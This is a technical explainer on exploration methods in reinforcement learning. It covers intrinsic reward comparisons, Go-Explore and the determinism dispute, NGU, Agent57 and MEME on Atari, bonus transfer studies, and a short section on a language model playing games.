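One example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup, the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but switches off a display for good. Playing keeps the display on but doesn't reveal whether the alarm will ring. The display shows a digit that depends on which button the agent presses, in a colour that depends on a fair coin. The agent knows these rules from the start, so it learns nothing about the machine by watching the display. With either option, the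 agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

Viteri and colleagues compare policies by whether the experience from one can be used to imitate the experience from another. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if someone who has A's history, but doesn't know which possible world they are in, could produce an imitation of B's history. They may use random numbers and let A run for longer. In every possible world, the imitation must match the probabilities of B's histories to any desired accuracy.

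By this criterion, inspecting is better than playing. An imitator with the inspector's history can copy the alarm readings and use the known rules to generate what the display would have shown. But the player's history isn't enough to reproduce the startup answer, because any finite silence looks the same whether the alarm will ring later or never. The imitator's answer will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of these two cases. A policy that inspects with probability s has a worst-case error of (1 − s)/2, which is zero only if the policy always inspects.

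Three common intrinsic rewards nevertheless favour playing:

- A count bonus pays 1/√(N + 1) for a reading that the agent has seen N times before. After inspecting, almost every reading is the same, so the total over H steps is at most 2√H + 2. Pressing one button all the time in play mode earns at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. Over 10,000 steps, that is at most 202 for inspecting and at least 278 for playing. Every policy that maximises this bonus skips inspection when H is 64 or more.
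- A reward for surprise pays 1 bit for the colour of each display reading, forever. Every policy that maximises the discounted total skips inspection, whatever the discount factor.
- Empowerment, a reward for influence over later observations, pays 1 bit whenever the agent's buttons can determine the next digit. A display that is off gives the agent no influence, so the maximising policies never inspect.

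The surprise reward fails because of a noisy TV, but the empowerment reward would fail even if the colours never changed. It rewards the agent for being able to control the digit, although the agent already knows what the buttons do. The count bonus in this example is much simpler than the image-based versions that researchers use on Atari, so the same result may not occur in every game.

Rewards for changes in the agent's beliefs do better. For any finite number of steps, information gain favours inspecting, as does the Brier reward, which is the sum of the squared changes in the probabilities that the agent gives to the possible worlds. But some measures of change can favour learning less. In another example, the agent can learn four hidden bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never the fourth. If the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in probability, learning four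 bits at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, for a total of 3. The agent therefore prefers to learn fewer bits in smaller steps. Information gain gives a reward of 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so the agent prefers to learn all four.

Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many possible worlds, none of them ruled out at the start, total information gain and the total Brier reward rise with every strict improvement in exploration. The alarm has infinitely many possible worlds, one for each delay, and there the undiscounted total over unlimited time does not always rise when exploration improves. A player eventually hears any alarm that rings, and a long silence makes a later ring increasingly unlikely. The player's average uncertainty therefore also shrinks to zero, and every policy gains the same 2 bits. With any discount factor below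 1, information gain favours inspection again.

They also construct a score that rewards every strict improvement for any set of worlds. The score adds up the errors in imitating a suitable list of other experiments, and no general algorithm can compute it. In a small planning study, policies that minimised a finite version of these errors beat Brier policies on 18 of 22 sets of worlds, tied on two and lost on two. An earlier benchmark had produced no wins over Brier.

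These results concern policies that maximise a reward exactly, and Viteri and colleagues make no claim about training. An agent that learns by trial and error would probably inspect the machine now and then before settling on playing, so its training data could contain the answer even though its final policy never inspects the machine.

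## How was Montezuma's Revenge solved?

Montezuma's Revenge has three distinct levels. Every later level is nearly the same as the third except for the timing of events, so an agent that finishes level 3 has in effect finished the game. RND only occasionally finished level 1. Go-Explore, which a team at Uber AI Labs announced in November 2018, finished all three levels. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, describes the mature version of the algorithm.

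| Method | Year | Score | Outside help |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 0 | None |
| DQN with pseudo-counts | 2016 | 3,439 | None |
| RND | 2018 | 8,152 | None |
| Backward algorithm | 2018 | 74,500 | Human demonstration, resets |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 43,791 | Resets |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 97,728 | Domain knowledge |
| Go-Explore | 2021 | 1,731,645 | Resets, domain knowledge |

The 74,500 is a high score and the other figures are averages. For comparison, an average human scores 4,753 and human experts about 34,900. "Resets" means the algorithm can save the game and restart from any saved point. "Domain knowledge" means facts about the game that researchers supply by hand, such as which room the player is in.

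Salimans and Chen's agent scored 74,500 points after training on a single human demonstration. Their lock experiment showed that an agent can learn a long route fairly quickly once somebody has found it. Go-Explore finds the route itself and then uses their method to learn it.

### Detachment and derailment

Go-Explore's designers began with a diagnosis of why bonuses had stalled. They named two problems, detachment and derailment.

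Detachment means losing track of a promising frontier, the edge of what the agent has explored. Stanley and Clune give the example of an agent that starts between the entrances to two mazes. Novelty bonuses lead it halfway through the west maze. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, where everything is new, and it explores that one to the end. The unexplored second half of the west maze would still give a full bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonuses on the way there. Its network has probably also forgotten the route, since neural networks tend to lose old skills as they train on new data. Letting the bonuses grow back over time may not help, because the agent can then switch between the mazes in the same way forever.

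Derailment happens when an agent fails to get back to a place it knows because it explores on the way. Suppose a room lies at the end of an exact sequence of 200 actions. An agent that knows the sequence but takes a wrong action 1% of the time gets there in about 13% of attempts. At 5%, it gets there about once in 29,000 attempts. In most games, an agent can recover from some mistakes, so the real odds are better, but they still get worse with distance.

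An agent that takes fewer random actions can reach a distant room more safely, but it explores little once it gets there. Many agents start with a high rate of random actions and lower it during training, so they can reach the room only when they hardly explore any more. Algorithms such as PPO choose actions at random from a learned policy and often add a bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out. That bonus applies equally in familiar and unfamiliar places, so it has the same drawback.

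### The archive

Go-Explore separates travelling from exploring. In the version for Atari games with resets, the first phase uses no neural network at all. It starts with an archive that contains only the opening of the game, and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a saved state from the archive.
2. Return to it by loading the saved game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Save any new kind of state, along with the actions that led to it.

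Go-Explore groups similar screens into cells to decide what counts as new. The 2018 version shrank each screen to a grey image 11 pixels wide and 8 high, with eight shades, and treated screens with the same shrunken image as one cell. That allows about 3 × 10^79 cells, but the game never produces most of these images. If the agent reaches a known cell with a higher score, or by a shorter route, the new state and route replace the old ones.

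Like the length of a SimHash code, the size of the image determines how coarsely the algorithm groups screens, and the best size varies from game to game. The 2021 version therefore adjusts the width, height and number of shades during the search. It tries different settings on a sample of recent screens and keeps the ones with the highest value of

evenness / √(|n/T − 1| + 1)

Here n is the number of cells the settings produce and T is the target number of cells. Evenness measures how equally the screens are spread over the cells. It is 1 when every cell holds the same number of screens. Producing twice as many cells as the target divides the result by about 1.4.

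Go-Explore picks a cell with probability proportional to

1 / √(C + 1)

where C is the number of earlier rounds of exploration that passed through the cell. A cell with C = 99 has a tenth of the weight of one with C = 0. The formula is almost the same as a count-based bonus, but the agent doesn't have to learn a policy that pursues it. The algorithm simply starts from the chosen cell, so the west maze stays available however long the agent spends in the east one. (A later version, Intelligent Go-Explore, leaves the choice to a language model.)

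From the chosen cell, the agent takes 100 random actions, repeating its previous action 95% of the time. It holds each move for about 20 actions on average, or a little over a second of play, so it travels farther than it would if it chose a new random action every time.

The combination lock shows why such crude exploration can be enough. Suppose the agent saves its position after every correct press. If it always restarted from the farthest saved position, it would need two tries per step on average, or 40 for a 20-step lock. If it chose among all its saved positions with equal probability, it would need about 420. Random pressing from the start takes about a million episodes.

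The 2018 version of Go-Explore that used shrunken screens found 37 rooms on average and finished level 1 in 65% of runs. It returned to earlier points by loading saved games. In a deterministic game, it could also get back to them by replaying the recorded actions, but Stanley and Clune report that it solved the first level 45 times faster by loading.

### From a recording to a policy

The first phase produces a list of joystick moves that works only if the game unfolds exactly as it did before. One delayed jump can ruin everything after it. The second phase, called robustification, trains a neural network that can cope with such variations.

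Go-Explore's second phase uses Salimans and Chen's backward algorithm. The agent trains with PPO, starting near the end of a recorded run. Each time the agent scores at least as well as the recording did from that point, the starting point moves earlier in the run. Human demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, but Go-Explore can produce more demonstrations by running its first phase again. The 2021 version trains each network on ten recordings from separate runs and starts some episodes at the normal beginning of the game.

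The recordings also help with scaling rewards. Rewards in one Atari game may be a thousand times larger than in another, so researchers often clip every reward to +1 or −1. A small penalty then counts as much as a large treasure, which is harmful in a game like Pitfall. Since the recordings show how much reward each game offers, Ecoffet and colleagues instead multiply all of a game's rewards by one number, which preserves their relative sizes.

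The trained network often outscores the recordings it learned from. On Montezuma's Revenge without domain knowledge, the first phase averaged 24,758 points and the trained networks averaged 43,791. On Gravitar, however, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

### The dispute over determinism

The announcement of 26 November 2018 reported average scores of 35,410 with shrunken screens and 469,209 with domain knowledge. Some agents passed 2 million points, well above the human record of about 1.2 million. In these tests, the game began with a random number of idle steps, up to 30, and was deterministic after that.

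Other researchers objected that this was an easier problem than the one earlier methods had solved. RND was trained and scored with sticky actions, which Atari researchers had adopted partly to stop agents from exploiting a deterministic game. Go-Explore faced no randomness in either phase except the idle start, and it could also load saved games. Some critics described it as exhaustive search followed by imitation. Others thought the 11 × 8 image suited Montezuma's Revenge unusually well, because the player causes most of the changes on the screen, so the image tracks the player's position.

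Joost Huizinga, one of the designers, agreed that shrunken images would probably work poorly in 3-D games. But he argued that searching through every combination of player, enemies and objects would be intractable, and that merging many states into one cell made the search possible.

In a note on 3 December, Stanley and Clune distinguished randomness in testing from randomness in training. They agreed that a finished agent should handle randomness. But robots usually train in simulators, which can be made deterministic, so Stanley and Clune saw no reason to give up that advantage when only the final policy matters. They accepted that an agent that has to learn directly in the real world must train with randomness. They had not tested Go-Explore with randomness in training, and they acknowledged that RND held the record under that condition.

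They also tested the existing networks with sticky actions, and on 12 December reported results for networks that had trained with sticky actions in the second phase. These are the average scores on Montezuma's Revenge:

| Randomness | Shrunken screens | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Idle start only | 35,410 | 469,209 |
| Sticky actions in testing only | 19,540 | 72,543 |
| Sticky actions in second phase and testing | 33,836 | 281,264 |

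The original networks clearly relied on determinism, since sticky actions cut the score with domain knowledge by 85%. Retraining recovered nearly all the lost points with shrunken screens and more than half of them with domain knowledge. Even the lowest score in the table was above the previous record of 11,347, so the objection about testing did not invalidate the result. The objection about training still applied, because the search had taken place in a deterministic game.

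Readers also pointed out two papers that had scored above zero on Pitfall. Stanley and Clune kept their claim to be first because both papers had used a purely deterministic version of the game.

### The results in *Nature*

For the 2021 paper, Ecoffet and colleagues tested the trained networks with both sticky actions and idle starts. They chose eleven games known to be hard to explore or on which earlier methods had not reached human level. Without domain knowledge, Go-Explore beat the average human on all eleven. It also beat the best earlier result on ten and tied it at the maximum score on the eleventh, Freeway.

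On Montezuma's Revenge, Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier method tested with sticky actions. On Pitfall it averaged 6,954, just above the average human score of 6,463. No earlier method had scored any points on Pitfall with sticky actions. The 2018 version that used shrunken screens had found 22 rooms of Pitfall but no treasure, partly because different rooms can look identical.

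With domain knowledge, a cell for Pitfall consisted of the room number and the player's rough position. For Montezuma's Revenge, it also included the level and the keys the player held. Small handwritten programs extracted these facts from the screen. Only the search used them, so the trained network still received only pixels as input. The average scores rose to 102,571 on Pitfall, where the maximum is 112,000, and to 1,731,645 on Montezuma's Revenge.

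The second figure depends mostly on the time limit of 400,000 frames, because an agent that can finish level 3 can keep finishing near-copies of it until time runs out. Without the limit, one agent frequently scored over 40 million in about 58 hours of game time. The researchers had to fix a bug in the Atari software, which reset the score at 1 million and recorded this as a loss of a million points. No earlier agent had scored high enough to trigger the bug.

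The first phase alone found routes with better-than-human scores in all 55 Atari games that the researchers tried. According to the preprint, 83.6% of these scores were higher than those of the best existing algorithms, while NVIDIA's *Retracing AI’s Steps* gives the figure as 85.5%. These are scores for recordings in deterministic games. For the 44 games outside the main eleven, the researchers did not train networks, because other algorithms could already play those games well and the second phase is expensive. (Agent57, which appeared shortly before, beat the average human on all 57 games of the usual set without resets, but also without sticky actions.)

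For most games, ten searches and one round of training used 30 billion frames, or about 16 years of play at normal speed. Most RND runs had used about one year of play.

### A robot arm

Ecoffet and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated robot arm, because an archive might work unusually well in Atari games. The arm had to pick up an object and put it on the correct one of four shelves, two of which were behind latched doors. It received a positive reward only when the object reached that shelf. Roboticists often restrict an arm's movements to make grasping easier to discover, but here all nine joints could move freely.

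PPO alone never found a reward in a billion frames. Go-Explore's first phase found ways to put the object on every shelf within 20 million frames. Its cells recorded the gripper's rough position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch. After the second phase, 198 of 200 runs had produced a policy that did the task reliably.

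The most useful comparison was with PPO plus a count-based bonus of 1/√n, where n counted visits to the same cells. It had the same domain knowledge and trained for 2 billion frames, yet it never found a reward. All 20 of the runs analyzed discovered how to grasp the object, but in 18 of them the count for grasping was at least ten times lower than the count for touching it. The agents received a large bonus for grasping but could not repeat it reliably. This directly supports derailment, though a bonus-driven agent might also fail to repeat a grasp because grasping is hard to learn. The evidence for detachment is mainly the argument about the two mazes.

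### Returning without resets

A search that returns to saved game states can keep results that depended on luck. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot that has to cross a busy highway, with a safe overpass some distance away. With resets, the search can save the robot's position after each lucky step between the cars and eventually record a direct route across. This route replaces the one over the overpass because it is shorter. But the traffic is different every time, so there may be no policy that can follow the recorded route safely.

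Policy-based Go-Explore avoids this by having the agent return to a cell by playing the game with its usual randomness. It trains a goal-conditioned policy whose goals are cells. Distant targets are hard to learn, so the agent receives the cells along the best known route one at a time. It earns a reward of 1 for each target on the way and 3 for the last one. It may skip up to nine cells ahead, because it doesn't need to repeat every detour in the route. Some copies of the agent also replay successful routes from the archive so that the policy can learn from rare successes.

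To limit derailment, the agent becomes more random only when it is stuck. If it has gone k steps beyond the time the recorded route took to reach the next target, the algorithm divides the network's raw preferences for the actions by

1 + (k/100)²

At k = 0 this changes nothing. At k = 100 it halves the preferences, so an action that was 99 times as likely as another becomes about 10 times as likely. The agent can therefore follow familiar stretches precisely and still get past obstacles.

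After the agent reaches the chosen cell, it explores for a while, either by taking random actions or by giving the policy new targets, such as a neighbouring cell that isn't in the archive yet. The two methods worked equally well at the start of training, but over the whole run, exploring with the policy found about four times as many cells as random actions did. This is because the policy had to learn how to cross a given kind of obstacle only once, while with random actions, the agent had to find the way across by chance every time.

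With domain knowledge and sticky actions throughout, this version averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion. Both scores were still rising. The researchers ended each Montezuma's Revenge episode at the first death because the agent had learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards. It often finished the level on its last life, and a software bug then kept it from reaching the next level.

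### How much the extra help mattered

On Montezuma's Revenge with resets, domain knowledge multiplied the score by about 40. The score exaggerates the difference in exploration, because an agent that can repeat the last level keeps gaining points without exploring further. The number of rooms found is a better measure. In the 2018 experiments, domain knowledge let the first phase find 238 rooms instead of 37, in half as many steps.

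The domain knowledge also included some strategy. RND had struggled with the first level partly because it used keys on the nearest doors. Go-Explore's handmade cells distinguish a player who still has a key from one who has used it, so the search can save both states. The selection rule for this game also favoured the cell with the most keys at each location, and gave cells one level below the most advanced level a tenth of the usual weight. Ecoffet and colleagues found that using location in the selection rule helped greatly on Montezuma's Revenge but had little effect on Pitfall.

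The effect of resets is harder to assess. When both versions used domain knowledge, Go-Explore scored 18 times as much on Montezuma's Revenge with resets as without them, but the versions also differed in their training methods and amount of experience. Even without resets, Go-Explore scored eight times as much as the best earlier method, so its success did not depend on resets alone.

Go-Explore could restore saved games and used handmade cells, but neither kind of help had been enough by itself. In 2015, a planning algorithm by Nir Lipovetzky, Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner that could restore saved games scored 540 on Montezuma's Revenge. Tang and colleagues gave a count-based agent much the same information as Go-Explore's handmade cells, and their best agent scored 6,600. Both used far less computation than Go-Explore, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the gain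 came from keeping an archive of states and returning to them.

Ecoffet and colleagues tested the policy-based version of Go-Explore only with domain knowledge, so they have no score for Go-Explore without either domain knowledge or the ability to restore saved simulator states. RND used neither when it scored 8,152.

### A language model at the controls

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, reportedly played through level 3 of Montezuma's Revenge, with the game paused while it thought. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model finishes Valve's Portal on its own* describes a similar arrangement for Portal, a 3-D puzzle game. A user, CozyBlaze, connected the model to the game through software that pressed the buttons and paused play whenever the model needed time. Astra finished the game without a walkthrough or scripted help.

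Unlike DQN, a model like this starts with prior knowledge that keys open doors and that skulls are probably dangerous, which can guide it toward the key long before the first reward. Its training data may also cover the game itself, which dates from 1984 and has many published maps and walkthroughs. A successful run therefore can't show how much the model discovered during play and how much it recalled from training. Pausing also makes timing much easier, whereas the Atari agents in this section chose an action 15 times per second of play.

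ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out, provides better evidence about exploration. R&D World reports that Astra scored 99.9% on it with an adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between calls. In a run with that adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels it completed. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model kept notes on objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans. Such notes can help prevent detachment, because a written plan remains available after the model tries something else. But the model started with a great deal of prior knowledge, so its success doesn't explain how an agent without any could learn to explore.

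## Can one exploration method work across all Atari games?

RND raised scores on Montezuma's Revenge and lowered them on James Bond, and Go-Explore's best results depended on cells that researchers had designed by hand. A general method would have to do well on every kind of game with the same settings. To compare scores across the usual 57 Atari games, researchers convert each one to a percentage:

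100 × (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

An agent that matches the average human scores 100%. Papers often report the median over the 57 games, which can be very high even if an agent learns nothing on several of them.

### A bonus that starts again every episode

To prevent the detachment that Go-Explore's designers had described, Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, combined a fading bonus with one that resets. Their agent, NGU, earns most of its intrinsic reward for episodic novelty, which is novelty relative to the current episode only. At each step it does the following:

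1. An encoder trained with an inverse model, as in ICM, turns the screen into a feature vector.
2. The agent looks up the most similar vectors, for example the nearest ten, in an episodic memory that is empty at the start of each episode.
3. A formula called a kernel gives each of these neighbours a similarity K between 0 and 1.
4. The agent computes the episodic bonus from the sum of the similarities.
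5. It multiplies this bonus by a factor for lifetime novelty, and adds the new vector to the memory.

The kernel and the episodic bonus are

K = 0.001 / (d²/m + 0.001) and bonus = 1 / (√(sum of K) + 0.001)

where d is the distance between two vectors and m is a running average of the squared distance to near neighbours. An identical vector has K = 1 and counts as one full visit. A vector at the typical distance counts as about a thousandth of a visit, and one at a tenth of that distance as about a eleventh. The sum is a pseudo-count for the episode, so the bonus has the familiar 1/√N form.

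Suppose the agent reaches a spot whose ten nearest memories are all at the typical distance, and then keeps coming back to it. If m stays the same, the bonus changes as follows:

| Earlier visits to the spot in this episode | Sum of similarities | Episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 9.9 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 4.01 | 0.50 |
| 10 or more | 10 | 0.32 |

The first return costs the agent 90% of the bonus. After ten visits the bonus stops falling, because only ten neighbours count. (The full algorithm also treats very small distances as zero and pays nothing if the total similarity exceeds a limit.)

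The factor for lifetime novelty comes from RND:

α = 1 + (RND error − its average) / its standard deviation

NGU clips α to between 1 and 5. If RND's error is two standard deviations above average, α is 3 and a bonus of 9.9 becomes 29.7. On a familiar screen α is 1, so RND can increase the episodic bonus but never reduce it. NGU empties the episodic memory before each episode, so a corridor that the agent has walked a thousand times gives nearly as large a bonus as before. The agent can therefore keep collecting bonuses all the way to the unexplored end.

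Badia and colleagues tested the bonus without any task reward in a maze. The layout changed every episode, and the wall colours changed at random every step. The agent learned to follow each branch to its end and then backtrack to the nearest unexplored one. RND alone, and a version of NGU with untrained features, learned only to avoid the walls, because touching one ended the episode. The random colours made every screen count as new, so these agents received a high enough bonus by moving back and forth between two squares.

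### One network, 32 policies

A bonus that never disappears would distract the agent forever, so NGU also learns a policy that ignores the bonus. The agent learns from 32 versions of the reward r = e + βi at once, where e is the task reward, i is the bonus, and β ranges from 0 to 0.3. One network learns all 32 policies by taking the choice of β as an input. The policy with β = 0 is trained only on the task reward, and researchers use it to measure the final score. The discount factor falls from 0.997 for this policy to 0.99 for the most exploratory one.

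Because the policies share weights, the greedy policy can use what the exploratory ones learn about moving around and staying alive, even before the agent has found any task reward. The network also receives the latest rewards as inputs and keeps a memory of the episode. It needs these because the same screen may give a reward of 9.9 at one moment and 0.32 later.

NGU builds on R2D2, a version of DQN that has such a memory and learns from many copies of the game. After 35 billion frames per game, its median score was 1,344% of human level. On Pitfall it averaged 8,400 points, compared with about 6,500 for the average human, though its runs varied widely. Badia and colleagues describe it as the first agent to score above zero there without demonstrations, handmade features or resets. It explored an average of 46 rooms per episode and had to cross 14 before its first reward. Versions with smaller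 families of two or eight policies stayed slightly below zero.

The RND factor helped on some games and hurt on others. Without it, NGU's score on Montezuma's Revenge fell from 10,400 to 3,000. But a version with a single policy and no RND reached 15,200 on Pitfall, the study's best result on that game. Badia and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that many Pitfall rooms look alike and that the on-screen timer makes old rooms look new.

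NGU also lost points on games that need little exploration. It scored 68,700 on Beam Rider, while R2D2 with the same learning rule and no bonus scored 111,100. On Surround, where the player has to trap an opponent, NGU did about as well as random play.

### Agent57 chooses how much to explore

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, traced part of this problem to the shared network. In a test room with one coin, picking up the coin pays 1 and ends the episode. The greedy policy should go straight to the coin, while an exploratory policy should avoid it and visit every other square. As the largest β increased, NGU's single network had to represent increasingly different values for the two policies, and the greedy one began to fail. Agent57 uses two networks with separate weights and adds their outputs:

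Q = Q_e + βQ_i

One network learns from the task reward and the other from the intrinsic reward, so each can adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. Using separate networks kept the greedy policy reliable in the coin room and brought the score on Surround close to the maximum.

The second change is that Agent57 uses a multi-armed bandit to choose which policy gathers data, whereas NGU gave all 32 policies equal time on every game. At the start of each episode, Agent57 picks a policy at random half the time and otherwise uses a simplified version of UCB1, with the game score as the reward. The bandit uses scores from only the last 160 episodes, because the policies change as they learn. On Gravitar and James Bond, it favoured exploratory policies at first and greedier ones later.

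The bandit also chooses the discount factor, which can now be as high as 0.9999. At 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps 5% of its value, while at 0.9999 it keeps 90%. The higher value matters in Skiing, where the time penalties for missed gates are applied only at the end. Agent57 also trains its memory on sequences twice as long.

Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing. That is about 41 years of play at normal speed. The following figures from Badia and colleagues show how much of the improvement came from novelty (their median for NGU differs slightly from the 1,344% above):

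| Agent | Novelty bonus | Games above human | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2, same learning rule | No | 52 | 1,458% |
| R2D2 with bandit | No | 54 | 2,358% |
| NGU | Yes | 51 | 1,360% |
| Agent57 | Yes | 57 | 1,933% |
| MuZero | No | 51 | 2,382% |

MuZero, which plans with a learned model of the game, had the highest median score but played Venture no better than random. R2D2 with a bandit over discount factors beat the human score on 54 games without a novelty bonus, and had a higher median than Agent57. The bonus seems to have mattered mainly for the last few games. Even Skiing did not require it, because R2D2 with a fixed discount factor of 0.9999 also beat the human score there. That discount factor made learning unstable on other games, so the agent needed a way to choose the discount factor for each game.

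One objection to this result is that Agent57 played without sticky actions, as Go-Explore did at first, though it could not load saved games.

### Human level with 200 times less data

A successor called MEME partly answers the objection. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) report that MEME beat the human benchmark on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. With sticky actions in both training and testing, it needed 505 million frames, and its average score over all games fell from 4,087% to 3,463%. Kapturowski and colleagues attribute the drop to the inverse model, which trains on the action the agent chose even when the game repeats an old action instead. The result shows that an agent with the same kind of bonus does not need a deterministic game, though it doesn't show how Agent57 itself would have scored.

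MEME kept NGU's intrinsic reward and the bandit, and changed mainly how the agent learns:

- Every policy in the family, now 16 instead of 32, learns from all the data. In Agent57, an episode trained only the policy that had produced it.
- New value estimates feed into the learning targets immediately. Agent57 used a delayed copy of the network, which is more stable but slows the spread of news about a rare reward. MEME stays stable by ignoring updates that would push an estimate further from the delayed copy once it has already moved too far.
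- The agent reuses old experience more, rescales the errors of the different policies to a similar size, and has a deeper network.
- A separate output learns a smoothed version of the policy, because the action with the highest value can change from one update to the next.

Removing the second change hurt performance the most in tests on eight games. The saving ranged from 9-fold on Road Runner to 721-fold on Skiing. Private Eye, Pitfall and Montezuma's Revenge were still among the last games on which MEME reached human level, so faster learning had not made exploration easy. MEME also trained a separate network for each game, using the same settings.

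In *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration*, Fan and Xiao (2022) argue that Agent57 wasted much of its experience by trying to cover every unseen situation, valuable or not. Their agent mixes two policies and adjusts the mixture and each policy's randomness during training. It reached a median score of 1,146% and broke 22 human world records in 200 million frames. Its average score was about twice Agent57's, but an agent can have a high average and break many records without reaching human level on the hardest games.

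*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reports better-than-human performance with a much smaller budget, on the Atari 100K benchmark, which allows 100,000 actions, or just under two hours of play. Kapturowski and colleagues point out that such a tight budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easier.

### Do bonuses transfer between games?

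Agent57 and its successors changed many things at once, but Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) isolated the effect of the exploration bonus in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*. They tested four bonuses on the same agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow: RND, ICM, and pseudo-counts from CTS and PixelCNN. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and trained every version for 200 million frames with sticky actions. For comparison, they ran Rainbow with plain epsilon-greedy exploration and with NoisyNets, which explores by adding learned amounts of noise to the network's weights.

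On Montezuma's Revenge, all the bonuses beat epsilon-greedy. RND and the two kinds of pseudo-count averaged close to 5,000 points, so RND had no advantage over a method from 2016. ICM was only slightly better than the agents without a bonus. On the other six hard games with sparse rewards, however, Taïga and colleagues saw no visible benefit from bonuses, and epsilon-greedy was clearly ahead on Gravitar. These are some of the scores after 50 million frames:

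| Game | Epsilon-greedy | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 553 | 2,790 | 2,550 | 2,529 | 1,161 |
| Gravitar | 1,148 | 991 | 636 | 954 | 951 |
| Solaris | 2,273 | 2,347 | 1,921 | 1,444 | 2,076 |
| Private Eye | 128 | 320 | 949 | 680 | 12,156 |
| Seaquest | 4,916 | 5,037 | 19,228 | 3,708 | 3,332 |
| Robotank | 62 | 62 | 5 | 59 | 61 |
| Chopper Command | 6,438 | 2,087 | 6,505 | 6,010 | 5,840 |

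The last three games are easy to explore, yet CTS nearly quadrupled the score on Seaquest and sharply lowered it on Robotank. Over all 60 games in the study, each bonus helped on some and hurt on about as many others, and was no more likely to help on games that are hard to explore. Only NoisyNets gave a general improvement over epsilon-greedy.

Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge might have made the bonuses too large for other games. Taïga and colleagues therefore retuned RND and CTS on five easier games, but neither did better on easy games outside that set. For both methods, the best weight was the smallest they tried, so an even smaller bonus might have done less harm. Training for a billion frames didn't change the overall result either. On the hard games, only RND on Montezuma's Revenge improved with the extra data.

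The study is a fair test of the bonuses by themselves, but not of the complete methods. An earlier version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), acknowledges leaving out other techniques that were critical to RND's original result. The study also left out the Monte Carlo return that pseudo-counts had relied on, and kept the discount factor at 0.99, although RND had done much better at 0.999. One possible reason for the small benefit is that Rainbow already replays surprising experiences more often, so it can learn from a rare reward without a bonus that draws it back to the same place.

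The NGU experiments offer a partial check, using a stronger agent and 175 times as many frames. Adding RND to R2D2 raised the score on Montezuma's Revenge from 2,300 to 10,400, but lowered it on Private Eye from 32,500 to 19,500 and on Solaris from 6,000 to 4,300. These results agree with Taïga and colleagues that success on Montezuma's Revenge predicts little about other games. NGU did better than RND. It also made large gains over R2D2 on Pitfall and Private Eye, but scored lower on Solaris and Venture.

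### When to explore

If a bonus helps in some situations and hurts in others, the agent may gain by choosing when to use it. An epsilon-greedy agent decides at every step whether to explore, Agent57 decides once per episode, and most bonuses apply throughout training. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) studied an option in between, where the agent explores for part of an episode and then returns to its greedy policy. While exploring, it either acts at random or pursues only the RND reward.

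The switch can follow a fixed schedule or respond to what happens in the game. For the second kind, Pîslar and colleagues used the gap between what the agent expected k steps ago and what it has found since:

| V(s_{t−k}) − (discounted rewards since then) − γ^k V(s_t) |

Here V is the agent's value estimate, and the outer bars mean absolute value. If the agent expected a return of 10, has collected 2 and now expects another 5, the gap is 3, ignoring discounting. A large gap suggests the agent understands this part of the game poorly, so it starts to explore. Because reward sizes differ greatly between games, the threshold adjusts automatically to produce a chosen switching rate.

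On seven Atari games, switching between exploring and exploiting within episodes gave better overall scores than choosing between them at every step or once per episode, both with random actions and with RND. The total share of time spent exploring did not alone predict the score. On Frostbite and Gravitar, Pîslar and colleagues compared agents that explored 10% of the time, always in bursts of ten steps. The agent that responded to the gap concentrated its bursts in certain parts of the episode and scored higher than the one that spaced them evenly. The evidence is limited to three runs per game, and researchers had already classed five of the seven games as hard to explore.

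## How can an agent seek novelty when every level is new?

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has the same 24 rooms in every episode, so a room becomes less novel with each visit. Many tasks do not repeat in this way. A household robot may have to work in homes it has never seen, and some games use procedural generation, building a new level from a random number at the start of every episode. Researchers model such tasks as contextual MDPs. Each episode begins by drawing a random context, such as the number that fixes the map, and the agent tries to maximise its return averaged over all contexts.

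Lifetime counts can fail in two opposite ways when every level is new. If the agent counts whole observations, almost every one is new, as with Atari screens, so the bonus is about the same everywhere. If it counts something coarser, such as its position on the map, the counts rise everywhere and the bonus disappears even on a map the agent has never seen. For example, it gets no bonus for reaching the top-left corner because it has visited that corner on many earlier maps.

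Researchers study the problem with several sets of generated tasks:

- MiniGrid has small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and balls, and the agent sees only part of the grid.
- Procgen has 16 arcade-style games with generated levels.
- NetHack is a notoriously hard game in which the player searches a generated dungeon for a magical amulet.
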